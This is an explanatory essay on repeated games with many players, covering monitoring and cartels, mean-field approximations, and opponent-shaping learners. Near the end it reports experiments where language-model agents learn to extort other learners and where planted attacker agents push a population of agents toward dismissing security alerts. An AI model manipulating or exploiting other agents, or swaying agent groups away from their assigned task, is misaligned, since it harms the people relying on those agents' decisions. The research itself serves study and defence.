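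The noise has to be large compared with one player's effect. In the example with the misread contributions, the noise in the *share* of recorded contributions has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n, which shrinks more slowly as n grows than one player's effect on the share, 0.8/n. If the recorder improved with the size of the group and misread each action with probability 1/n, the total would typically be off by only about one, and a single defection would remain as visible among a million players as among a hundred. Levine and Pesendorfer prove that their paradox goes away if the aggregate noise does not vanish too rapidly.

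In these models, players see only aggregates. *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games*, by Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, extends Sabourian's result to outcomes that depend on who did what and to strategies that treat other players differently from one another. Their limit on the number of pivotal players is enough for this extension because it means nearly everyone in a large population has little reason to consider how others will respond to their actions.

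Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that the folk theorem also holds with noisy public signals, as long as the signals are rich enough to tell deviations apart. Their result fixes the number of players and lets δ approach 1, whereas Green and Sabourian fix δ and let the number of players grow. Sufficiently patient players can wait for enough evidence to accumulate, however noisy it is. The prediction for a given population therefore depends on whether the players' patience or their number has the larger effect.

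### Logs that name each player

Now suppose the recorder publishes a separate entry for every player and still misreads one action in ten. A defection raises the probability of a bad entry under the defector's name from 0.1 to 0.9, whatever the size of the group. If defecting gains her 0.5 per round, a fine of 0.625 for every bad entry removes the temptation, because defecting raises her expected fine by 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Honest players are sometimes fined by mistake, but they pay only 0.0625 per round on average. After a hundred rounds, an honest player typically has about ten bad entries and a constant defector about ninety.

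The same log is of little use if the group can only punish everybody at once, for example with a price war after a low total. The chance that one defection triggers the punishment, multiplied by the defector's loss from it, must be at least 0.5. But an honest player's expected loss from the punishment cannot exceed what is at stake in a round, which is at most 1 if payoffs range from 0 to 1. One defection must therefore be at least half as likely to cause the punishment as honest errors are. In a large group, this is possible only if the threshold is so low that the total almost never falls below it. The punishment then has to be enormous, and players will care about it only if they look very far ahead.

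The table gives the smallest horizon that meets both conditions, where the horizon is 1/(1 − δ) rounds.

| Players | Horizon needed when everybody is punished together |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13 rounds |
| 1,000 | 27 million rounds |
| 10,000 | about 10^68 rounds |

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the general version in *Repeated Games with Many Players* (last revised April 2026). When individual behaviour is noisy, collective punishments can support cooperation only if the players' horizon grows roughly exponentially with the number of players. More accurate monitoring does not help, because the obstacle is randomness in what the players do or achieve.

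Real cartels with many members seem to rely on individual sanctions. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which covers more than 7,000 producers and over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors its members' sales, and those who break the rules can face searches, fines, impounded syrup and ultimately the loss of their farms. Members do not seem to fear that one producer's cheating would start a price war.

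Individual records give a small player influence over later behaviour only if the response can distinguish between individuals. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player who observes each of many small players separately, with noise. If the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria still converge to those of a game with a continuum of small players. For example, a government that can only choose between ten tax rates cannot use a million individual files to reward or punish each person separately. If it could decide separately whether to fine each taxpayer, it would have 2^1,000,000 possible responses, and that number would grow with the population.

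*A Folk Theorem under Anonymity* separates anonymity from noise and argues that anonymity alone cannot explain a failure to cooperate. That fits the cartel with perfect observation, where punishment hits every seller, so the sellers would do just as well if they knew only that somebody had cheated.

### Patience, information and group size

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result combines patience, monitoring and group size in one condition. They begin with an alarm that rings if any player defects. If nobody makes mistakes, this one bit of information can keep any number of players cooperating. But if each player defects by mistake with probability 0.1, the alarm rings in almost every round of a large game, so one more defection rarely changes whether it rings.

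Channel capacity C measures the information available to the group. It is the most that the public signal can reveal, on average, about the players' individual outcomes in a round. Because the outcomes are independent, learning about one player reveals nothing about another, so C has to cover all n players. If C/n is much smaller than 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, the players behave almost as they would in a single round. The information needed to support cooperation at a given level of patience therefore grows in proportion to the number of players.

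A market price with a fixed amount of noise carries a bounded amount of information, however many sellers there are. Sellers who see only the price would therefore need a horizon at least proportional to their number. Ratings on a platform such as eBay contain separate information about each seller, so C grows with the number of sellers, and the same patience can be enough in a market of any size.

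A group can deter defection without observing everyone. If the group in the earlier example audits a random 1% of players each round, a defection raises the defector's chance of a bad entry by 0.8 percentage points. A penalty worth 62.5 then deters her, whether there are a hundred players or a million. Sugaya and Wolitzky use random audits of this kind to prove that a folk theorem holds if (1 − δ)n·log(n)/C goes to zero. This sufficient condition differs from their necessary condition only by a factor of log n.

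The condition is also weaker than it may look, because it limits only the average player's temptation. In one example, a seller chooses between high and low quality, and many buyers decide whether to buy. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, and one bit of information about her behaviour can keep her honest with any number of buyers. Her temptation, averaged over the population, is of order 1/n, so the theorem does not rule this out. A participant whom everyone watches can thus have strong reasons to consider how others will respond, even if almost nobody else has such reasons.

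Patience also matters less, on average, than the bound of Pai and colleagues suggests. That bound grows like 1/(1 − δ) because it covers what could happen after any particular history. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, limit incentives over the whole game, and their bound grows only like the square root of 1/(1 − δ). If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, their bound grows tenfold instead of a hundredfold. To see why, suppose an employer reviews a worker after T days. Chance moves her total score by about √T, so the probability that any one day's work decides the review is only of order 1/√T.

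Good records and individual rewards are not always enough to sustain cooperation. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) add players who always take the same action, whatever the incentives. Cooperation fails in a large population if that action secures more than the average payoff. For instance, if these players never contribute to a public good, voluntary provision is impossible even if the other players can reward individual contributors. Provision becomes possible if the other players can also penalise non-contributors.

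There is less experimental evidence than theory. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2013 study by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni, which included public monitoring and found that larger groups cooperated less. Sugaya and Wolitzky call for more systematic evidence and suggest testing their prediction that, in large groups, individual sanctions work much better than collective ones, even when information is scarce.

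### Mean-field equilibria and long horizons

Researchers who model very many agents over time often use a continuum of agents as an approximation. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced mean-field games for this purpose, as did Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in separate work. Each agent has a state, such as a location or a stock of goods. Her reward and next state depend on her own state and action and on the distribution of states in the population. In a mean-field equilibrium, her strategy is optimal given how the distribution will change over time, and the distribution changes that way when everyone uses this strategy.

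If all players in a finite game adopt the mean-field strategy, they form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, with epsilon of order 1/√n under standard conditions. Most of this error comes from chance rather than any player's influence. One player changes the distribution by at most about 1/n, but random differences between players move the distribution about 1/√n from its predicted path, so rewards differ slightly from those for which the strategy is optimal.

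The mean-field strategy is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game, but the finite game may also have very different equilibria. If n sellers can see one another's outputs, near-competitive behaviour and the cartel are both equilibria. Mean-field models leave out the cartel because each agent responds only to her own state and the predicted distribution, so nobody retaliates. The theorems of Green and his successors justify this omission when observation is noisy enough.

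The error can also grow quickly with the number of rounds. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, derive an upper bound of order

H²(1 − L^H)/((1 − L)√n)

for a game of H rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. Here L limits how strongly a difference between two population distributions can grow from one round to the next. If L is 1/2, differences fade, and the factor (1 − L^H)/(1 − L) stays below 2. If L is 2, that factor is about a thousand after 10 rounds and about a million after 20.

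For example, suppose a million people each start on the left or the right by flipping a coin, and any imbalance between the sides then grows by 41% per round. In the continuum, the split stays exactly even. With a million people, the initial split is typically off by about 0.05 percentage points. After 20 rounds this imbalance has grown about a thousandfold, and nearly everyone is on the same side. A strategy that is optimal for an even split may then do very badly.

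Yardim and colleagues prove that such failures are unavoidable in general. In some games with continuous rewards and dynamics, a player can gain an amount proportional to H by abandoning the mean-field strategy, unless n is at least of order 2^H, which is about a thousand for 10 rounds, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40. Finding a mean-field equilibrium can also be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general n-player game, which removes one of the main reasons for using the approximation.

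Similar results hold for games without a last round. If the dynamics never magnify differences between distributions, the error with n players is of order 1/√n, times a factor that grows as players become more patient. Otherwise, in the worst case, the error shrinks no faster than n to the power −log₂(1/δ), where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, reducing the error to a tenth can take nearly four million times as many players.

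Researchers are still studying when continuum models describe finite populations well. Kalai and Shmaya (2013), in *Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, develop a theory of large repeated games that does not require independent types or a known number of players. Iijima and Oyama (2025) look for conditions under which continuum predictions are limits of finite-population predictions when new agents keep arriving at random.

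A large mean-field error does not by itself give one player much control. In the example with the million people, someone who starts on the left instead of the right shifts the initial split by one millionth. The dynamics magnify her shift and the effect of everyone else's coin flips equally. Her choice decides which side the population ends up on only if the others are almost exactly tied, which has a probability of at most about 0.08%. She can exploit the instability only if she knows about such a tie in time, or can shift the split by much more than one person normally could.

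## Opponent shaping when there are many other learners

An agent whose opponents are still learning can try to steer what they learn, which computer scientists call opponent shaping. The usual target is a naive learner, which improves its own payoff while treating everyone else as fixed. In the n-seller market, a naive seller would raise her output a little whenever a higher output would have earned her more, given the others' latest outputs. A seller who knows that the others learn this way can choose her own output partly to influence what they do next.

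### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first algorithm of this kind, known as LOLA. An agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, depends on adjustable numbers θ. A naive learner changes θ in the direction that raises its payoff V. A LOLA agent instead considers the payoff it would get after its opponent's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). This adds a correction to the ordinary slope of its payoff:

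η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

Here η is the opponent's learning rate. The first derivative measures how much the opponent's behaviour affects the LOLA agent, and the second measures how much the LOLA agent can change the direction of the opponent's learning.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players lose 1 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Two naive learners ended up defecting and lost 1.99 per round each. A LOLA agent lost 1.28 against a naive learner, which lost 1.54. Two LOLA agents lost 1.04 each, mostly by learning tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move). Each agent therefore had an incentive to switch from naive learning to LOLA, whichever its opponent used.

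LOLA is now mainly of historical interest. It looks only one learning step ahead, and it needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them. It also assumes every opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped.

The next group of methods learned to shape opponents by trial and error instead of using derivatives. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, an algorithm that plays a larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode of the original game, and the reward is that policy's total reward over the episode. Because the opponents learn between episodes, M-FOS can learn to accept a lower reward in one episode for higher rewards several episodes later. According to *Analysing the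 Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, whereas two M-FOS agents trained against each other learn to reciprocate.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified M-FOS into a single neural network called Shaper, whose memory lasts through many episodes. The memory lets Shaper reward or punish what the opponent has just done within an episode, and follow how the opponent is learning across episodes. A shaper without memory has to commit to a fixed policy while the opponent learns the best response to it. In rock–paper–scissors, such a shaper can do no better than choose at random.

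Shaper can help or harm the agents it shapes, depending on the game. In a coin-collecting game, it earned 4.63 per episode against a naive learner, which lost 3.35. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players move around a grid, Shaper earned 22.4 and the naive learner 21.5, while the naive baselines earned between 5.6 and 7.0.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in standard reinforcement learning. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result from the same position. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent i's advantage A_i with

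A_i + βγ · (sum of A_i over past rounds, discounted) · (sum of the other agents' current advantages),

where β is the weight on shaping and γ the discount factor. If the agent has done well lately, the extra term makes it more likely to repeat actions that benefit the others. If it has done badly, the same term favours actions that hurt them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's correction, under a technical assumption, multiplies the agents' advantages in a similar way.

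### LOLA in the n-seller market

Nearly all the tests of these algorithms have two players, but the effect of adding more can be calculated for the n-seller market. Suppose one seller uses LOLA and the other n − 1 are naive learners. After each market day, seller j changes her output by η times the slope of her profit, which is

1 − Q/n − q_j/n − q_j.

If the LOLA seller sells one more unit, this slope falls by 1/n, so seller j's next output falls by η/n. Each unit that seller j withholds raises the price by 1/n, which is worth q_i/n to the LOLA seller. Her influence on seller j therefore adds ηq_i/n² to the slope of her own payoff, and her influence on all the others adds

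η q_i (n − 1)/n².

One of the two factors of 1/n appears because the LOLA seller barely affects what each rival learns, and the other because each rival barely affects the price. Having more rivals to shape offsets only one of these factors, so the whole correction is of order 1/n. With η = 1/2 and an output of about 1/2, the correction is 0.06 with two sellers, 0.02 with ten and 0.0025 with a hundred.

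The same calculation applies whenever payoffs depend smoothly on a player's own action and the population mean. Foerster and colleagues note that their derivation holds for any number of agents, but they write out the formula for two, where this scaling is not visible.

Differentiating LOLA's objective gives another term, which Foerster and colleagues left out and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored. In the n-seller market, this term equals the change in price that the LOLA seller expects from the others' next learning step. It can be large in a market of any size while the others are still far from equilibrium, and it is zero once they stop learning. A seller who responds to it is only adjusting to a price change that would happen anyway, as a price taker with a good forecast would.

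### What a fixed commitment can earn

LOLA looks one step ahead, so a more patient shaper might do better. Suppose a seller fixes her output at q for good and waits until all the others have learned their best responses. Each of them then sells

(1 − q/n)/2,

which makes the price (n + 1)(1 − q/n)/(2n). Her profit is highest at

q = n(n + 1)/(2(n² + n + 1)),

where it exceeds her profit in the ordinary Nash equilibrium by

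(n − 1)²/(8(n² + n + 1)(2n + 1)²).

For large n, this is about 1/(32n²). No fixed output can earn her more once the others have adapted to it.

The last column of the table shows what happens if all the sellers use LOLA with η = 1/2, each treating the others as naive.

| Sellers (n) | Nash output | Best fixed output | Gain from committing alone | Change in each seller's profit if all use LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
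| 2 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.45% | −3.0% |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.462 | 0.51% | −4.4% |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.495 | 0.15% | −3.4% |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 0.49995 | 0.002% | −0.5% |

The committed seller sells more than in the Nash equilibrium, because the others learn to sell less in response. Her best output is almost exactly 1/2, so in this market a successful shaper sells about as much as a price-taker, who ignores her own effect on the price.

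A rival who adapts fully cuts her output by 1/(2n) for every unit the shaper adds. One learning step with η = 1/2 gives the same response, so a lone LOLA seller who assumes this learning rate settles at the best fixed output. If everybody uses LOLA, each seller expands to make the others cut their output, but none of them cuts it. Buyers benefit from the lower price, while each seller's loss shrinks only as 1/n because the small effects of all the others add up.

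Even a small cost removes the incentive to shape when there are many sellers. If predicting how the others learn costs a seller 0.1% of her Nash profit, shaping is profitable only with 13 or fewer sellers. In general, a daily cost of c makes shaping unprofitable beyond roughly 1/√(32c) sellers, so cutting the cost to a hundredth raises the limit only tenfold. The cost is also likely to grow with the population, because LOLA needs the parameters of every opponent and the full version of M-FOS takes all agents' parameters as its input. When Foerster and colleagues made LOLA agents estimate a single opponent's parameters from its behaviour, the agents cooperated less reliably in the coin game, picking up coins of their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with 80% when they had access to the parameters.

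A seller who learns from experience may never notice such a gain. If her daily profit varies randomly by 1% and she already knows her average Nash profit, she can detect the gain once the difference reaches two standard errors. This takes about 20 days in a market with two sellers, 170 days with ten and 700,000 days with a hundred. The time needed grows roughly as n⁴ because the gain shrinks as 1/n².

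The bound depends on rising costs, which keep any one seller from becoming large. In Osborne's example, costs are constant at 30 per unit, and the price is 120 − Q/n, where Q is total output and n is the number of firms. A firm that commits to 45n units leaves each of the others selling 45, and it earns 2,025 whatever the size of the market. The Nash profit with a hundred firms is 79. But the committed firm supplies half the market, so it is no longer small. If no firm can sell more than 180 units, the gain from committing falls to about 79 with a hundred firms and 8 with a thousand. Applying the bound to software agents would first require checking that they cannot scale up their activity in this way.

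The bound also requires the other learners to find their best responses. A learner that fails to may be open to much worse exploitation, as some language-model experiments show.

### Threats escape the bound

If the shaper's output is fixed, the other sellers gain nothing by pleasing her. A shaper with a memory can make her output depend on theirs, which changes their best responses.

Suppose there are a hundred sellers and each can sell at most 1. One of them, the shaper, commits to selling 0.53 as long as none of the other 99 sells more than 0.47. If anyone does, the shaper sells 1 until all of them are back within the limit. A rival who keeps to the limit earns 0.1384. A rival who permanently exceeds it can earn at most 0.1374, because the price falls, so complying is better. The shaper earns 0.1401, which is 11% more than in the Nash equilibrium. Committing to the best fixed output would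 have raised her earnings by 0.002%.

The threat works because each rival loses little by selling slightly less than she would like. Flooding the market lowers the price by only about 0.9%, but this is enough to make all 99 rivals sell a little less. Together they raise the price by much more than the shaper could by withholding her own output.

Teaching this arrangement to naive learners is much harder than sustaining it. If all the rivals start at their usual outputs, the shaper floods the market and earns almost nothing. A rival who cuts back alone earns slightly less, and the flood continues because 98 others are still above the limit. No rival benefits from complying until all of them do. With only two sellers, the single rival can end the flood by cutting back, so she can learn to do it by trial and error.

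The threat is also fragile, because if each rival slips above the limit on 1% of days, at least one does so on 63% of days. Noisy observation creates the same problem for large cartels. The commitment bound therefore covers shapers that act the same way whatever the others do, and a shaper that uses threats has to overcome the obstacles to punishment in large repeated games.

### Experiments with three to five players

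Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended shaping experiments beyond two players. They ran four games with three to five players, using five random seeds per experiment. In some experiments a single LOLA or Shaper agent faced naive learners, and others included several Shaper agents. Each episode had 100 rounds, and Shaper trained on sequences of 1,000 episodes while the naive learners updated after each episode.

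The games differ in how many players have to cooperate.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns a player 1 more point than cooperating, and each co-player who cooperates gives her 2 points.
- In the snowdrift game, one player is enough to clear the road for everyone, and those who shovel share the cost.
- In the commons game, everyone receives a benefit of 5 if enough players each pay a cost of 3.
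- In the stag hunt, about half the group has to hunt together, and everyone shares the catch, including those who stayed away.

With three players, a single Shaper exploited its co-players in all four games. With more players, its success varied, and it had particular difficulty in the commons game and the stag hunt. As groups grew, both shaping methods did worse relative to naive learning in the total payoff of all players. Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may not perform well in the limit of many players.

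This fits the 1/n calculation but is weak evidence for it. One player in five is still a large participant. In the prisoner's dilemma, a co-player's choice is worth 2 points whatever the group size, because payoffs are summed over co-players, not averaged. A shaper who turns every co-player from defection to cooperation gains 4 points per round in a group of three and 8 in a group of five, so the potential reward for shaping increases with n. Even as a share of the full payoff range, one co-player's choice still accounts for 22% with five players, compared with 40% with three.

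Thresholds complicate the comparison further. The commons game requires three cooperators whether it has four players or five. If each player cooperates with probability 1/2, the threshold is met 31% of the time with four players and 50% of the time with five, so the larger group is more likely to discover cooperation by chance. A player's influence is the same in both cases, because her choice has a 3/8 chance of deciding whether everyone gets the benefit.

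In the stag hunt, a player whose participation decides whether the hunt succeeds earns 1 by joining in a group of three, but only 0.6 in a group of five. This drop in the reward for cooperating at the threshold has nothing to do with shaping.

A harder search could explain much of the decline, because a shaper in a larger group has to influence several learners at once while each of them also reacts to all the others. Souly and colleagues list a single set of training settings, with a small network of 16 memory units. They might have found other strategies with a larger network or a longer search.

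In experiments with several Shaper agents, total payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were highest when about a third of the players were Shapers. When Shapers became the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. More Shapers helped in the snowdrift game, where only one player has to shovel. In the three-player games that need a majority, two Shapers coordinated, one cooperating and the other defecting, but they failed in larger groups.

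The training procedure for these Shapers created groups and kept the most successful ones, so each group evolved as a unit and its members did not learn separately. The results therefore indicate what a team of Shapers can achieve, but not whether any one member would gain by shaping on its own.

An experiment to test for vanishing influence would have to keep payoffs per player fixed, increase n well beyond five, and give the shaper more training as the problem gets harder. It would compare the shaper's own payoff with what it could earn as a naive learner. In a game like the n-seller market, the gain to a shaper with a fixed action should fall to about a quarter of its previous value each time n doubles.

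### Groups of seven and ten

Duque and colleagues have since applied Advantage Alignment to a somewhat larger group in Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if other apples are nearby, so a bush that the agents strip bare never recovers. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy ones. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, while all the other methods averaged below 1.

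The agents' behaviour depended on the weight β. At β = 0.5, most agents ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, they guarded individual bushes, drove off other agents and ate with moderate restraint, which gave the best score. At 2, they rotated between bushes and left some apples on each, which produced the highest total return but let greedy agents exploit them.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, studied InvestESG, a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. The standard version has five companies and three investors. They found that the original game was barely a dilemma, so they made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then achieved more total wealth than ordinary learners, and the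 same final climate risk with less spending.

They also varied the number of agents, using ten random seeds for each size. With more than two companies and two investors, ordinary learners that maximised the sum of everyone's rewards no longer found good policies. Advantage Alignment still reached about the same total wealth with up to ten agents.

Neither experiment measures what a lone agent gains by shaping. In Commons Harvest, five of the seven agents used the current version of the same policy during training, so each policy change altered most of the population at once. In InvestESG, all companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another. A policy change that benefits companies when they all adopt it may not benefit a company that adopts it alone.

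Advantage Alignment also has a built-in bias towards cooperation. Early in training, an agent tends to underestimate how well its improving policy will do, so its past advantages look positive. The extra term then rewards it for raising the other agents' returns. Duque and colleagues believe that this helps agents avoid bad equilibria before the bias fades. The bias does not have to weaken as the population grows. One agent may change each of the others' returns by only 1/n, but the n − 1 changes add up to an effect of order one. An agent rewarded for the others' total return therefore has a reason to cooperate in a population of any size, whereas an agent that shapes others for its own benefit gains only from the effect on its own return.

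### Language-model agents

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether language models can shape one another's training. They adapted M-FOS and Shaper into a method called ShapeLLM and applied it to a small model, gemma-2-2b-it. One copy, a naive learner, updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so it could learn from how the first had changed. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes.

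The table gives average rewards per round after training, over five random seeds for the shaping runs.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it kept cooperating for a reward of 0.10. It had failed to learn its best response, so a bound that assumes best responses does not apply here. In the stag hunt, the same method led to the best outcome for both players.

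These games had two players, one small model and a fixed set of actions. The opponent trained only on games against the shaper. If it had trained equally often with each of a hundred partners, each partner would have supplied only 1% of its data. Nobody has run such an experiment with ShapeLLM, so it is unknown how much influence a shaper would keep.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, to look for strategies that let language models cooperate without being exploited.

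Shaping can arise without a special algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, on repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents did not know whom they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt. They learned to cooperate with each other, but agents that faced only other learners, or knew from the start who their opponent was, ended up defecting.

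Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages. They first trained an agent against the fixed strategies until it could adapt to an unfamiliar opponent within a single game. Then they froze this agent and trained another against it. The second agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the opponent just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative. The results held over ten random seeds, and every game had two players.

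### Exploitation and cooperation lose the same reward

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in these experiments as earlier work on learning-aware agents did. Agents move away from constant defection because extorting naive learners raises their own reward, and agents that try to extort each other then end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) shows that a single learning-aware player in a group of naive learners faces an ordinary reward-maximisation problem, so it will learn to shape the others only if shaping raises its own reward.

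When agents affect one another only through a population average, the reward for shaping other learners shrinks as the number of learners grows. With a hundred learners, an agent with a fixed policy gains almost nothing by exploiting them or by trying to teach them restraint. Suppose one of a hundred sellers permanently sells 1/3, the quota that would be best if everybody kept to it. The others learn to sell slightly more than before, and her profit falls by 11%. If all hundred sellers adopted the quota, each would earn 32% more than in the Nash equilibrium, but she gets none of that gain because the others have no reason to copy her.

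Cooperation between pairs of self-interested learners is therefore not a good reason to expect it in large populations of them. The mechanism behind it in pairs requires each agent to have enough influence over the other to make extortion worthwhile. Agents in a large population may keep this influence if they meet in pairs, since each can respond to its current partner, but they mostly lack it if they share a fishery or sell into one large market.

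Whether this is good or bad depends on who benefits from the cooperation. In a fishery, it removes one way that boats might come to limit their catch, so protecting the fish stock may require quotas or penalties for individual boats. In the n-seller market, cooperation among the sellers would be a cartel, so buyers are better off if no seller finds it worthwhile to teach the others to form one.

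## When one agent can still move a large population

In the n-seller market, a seller who tries to influence the others gains little, partly because the others sell less when she sells more. In many other settings, people follow one another, for example by choosing the messaging app their friends use or selling shares because others are selling. Followers add to the first person's effect, which can make a large population much easier to move than its size suggests.

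### How followers multiply an effect

Suppose each of n agents settles on an action, expressed as a number, and its resting action rises by b when the population's average rises by 1. One agent now raises its own action by 1 and keeps it there. Let m be the change in the average once everyone has adjusted. Each of the other n − 1 agents has then moved by bm, so

m = (1 + (n − 1)bm)/n.

Solving for m gives

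m = (1/n)/(1 − b(n − 1)/n),

which is the same as 1/(n(1 − b) + b). The denominator works as an effective population size. It is the number of agents in a group that ignores the average and in which one member would have the same effect.

| Response slope (b) | Effect on the average, 100 agents | Effective size | Effect on the average, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.005 | 199 | 0.00005 |
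| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 50.5 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 10.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.0099 |

In the n-seller market, b is close to −1, so the other sellers' reactions halve one seller's effect on total output. At b = 0.99, one agent in a hundred can move the population as much as one of two agents who ignore each other.

For any fixed b below 1, one agent's effect still shrinks as 1/n, but it may become small only in a very large population. At b = 0.99, one agent among 10,000 has about the same effect as one among 100 agents that ignore the average. The incentive to manipulate grows even more with b. If an agent's loss from acting differently rises with the square of the deviation, the most it can gain by manipulating rises with the square of m. Among 100 agents, this gain is about 2,500 times larger at b = 0.99 than at b = 0.

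A manipulator has to wait for this gain. If agents adjust once per round, half the effect takes about 35 rounds to appear when b = 0.99, and the manipulator must keep taking its costly action during that time.

### Response slopes of language models

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured b directly by telling a language model another agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varying that opinion, and recording how far the model's own answer moved. The slope ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With five other agents instead of one, the slope rose from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. A slope of 0.67 triples one agent's effect in a large population.

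The slope depends on how the agents interact. When six agents debated in free text, the DeepSeek agents barely changed their positions and went on disagreeing, although DeepSeek had been the most responsive model one on one. The Claude and GPT agents converged. A slope measured with a simple questionnaire may therefore be of little use for predicting how agents respond when they negotiate or argue.

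Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, estimated the slope from a population's ordinary behaviour and then tested predictions based on it. Their agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, met in random pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The prompt rewarded them for matching their partner, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. Using runs without attackers, Magistrali and Shani estimated how an agent's probability of dismissing the alert rose with the number of dismissals it remembered. The slope at the population's resting point was 0.47.

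They then replaced some agents with attackers that always chose to dismiss. With 2, 4 or 5 attackers among 12 agents, forecasts of the remaining agents' average dismissal rate were off by less than one percentage point. Forecasts for attacks on larger populations were 2.5 to 3.3 points too high. The table gives the observed rates.

| Share of attackers | 12 agents | 24 agents | 48 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
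| None | 52.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| One third | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| One half | 68.8% | 68.1% | 67.4% |

A given share of attackers had nearly the same effect at every population size, so each attacker's effect shrank as the population grew. By the formula, a single attacker raises the others' dismissal rate by about three percentage points among 12 agents and by less than one among 48. We would expect this from the theorems when b is well below 1.

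The operator of a real system could estimate b by changing what a small random sample of agents sees about the population's behaviour and recording how they respond. An estimate from logs alone can be wrong, because agents that all react to the same news appear to react to one another. The operator should repeat the measurement at several levels of the average, since b may be 0.3 when 10% of agents use a new tool and 1.5 when half of them do.

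### Committed minorities

If b exceeds 1 over some range, a small rise in the average produces a larger further rise, and the population keeps moving until it reaches a level where b is below 1. The population can then have two resting points, such as two conventions that everyone would keep following once everyone followed them. The theorems' continuity conditions fail at the tipping point between them, where a slight change in the population produces a large change in the outcome.

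*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) looked for such tipping points. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last few encounters, and the prompt did not tell them that they belonged to a population. They still settled on a common name. The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one of two names and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other.

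The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the name. In comparable experiments with people it was 25%. Most of the populations had 24 agents, but the one with the 2% threshold had 48, so a single agent was enough. One agent is the smallest minority that 48 agents can have, so this result does not show that one agent could overturn a convention among 48,000. If the threshold is a fixed share, that would take 960 committed agents. One agent could do it in a population of any size only if the threshold stayed at one agent as the population grew.

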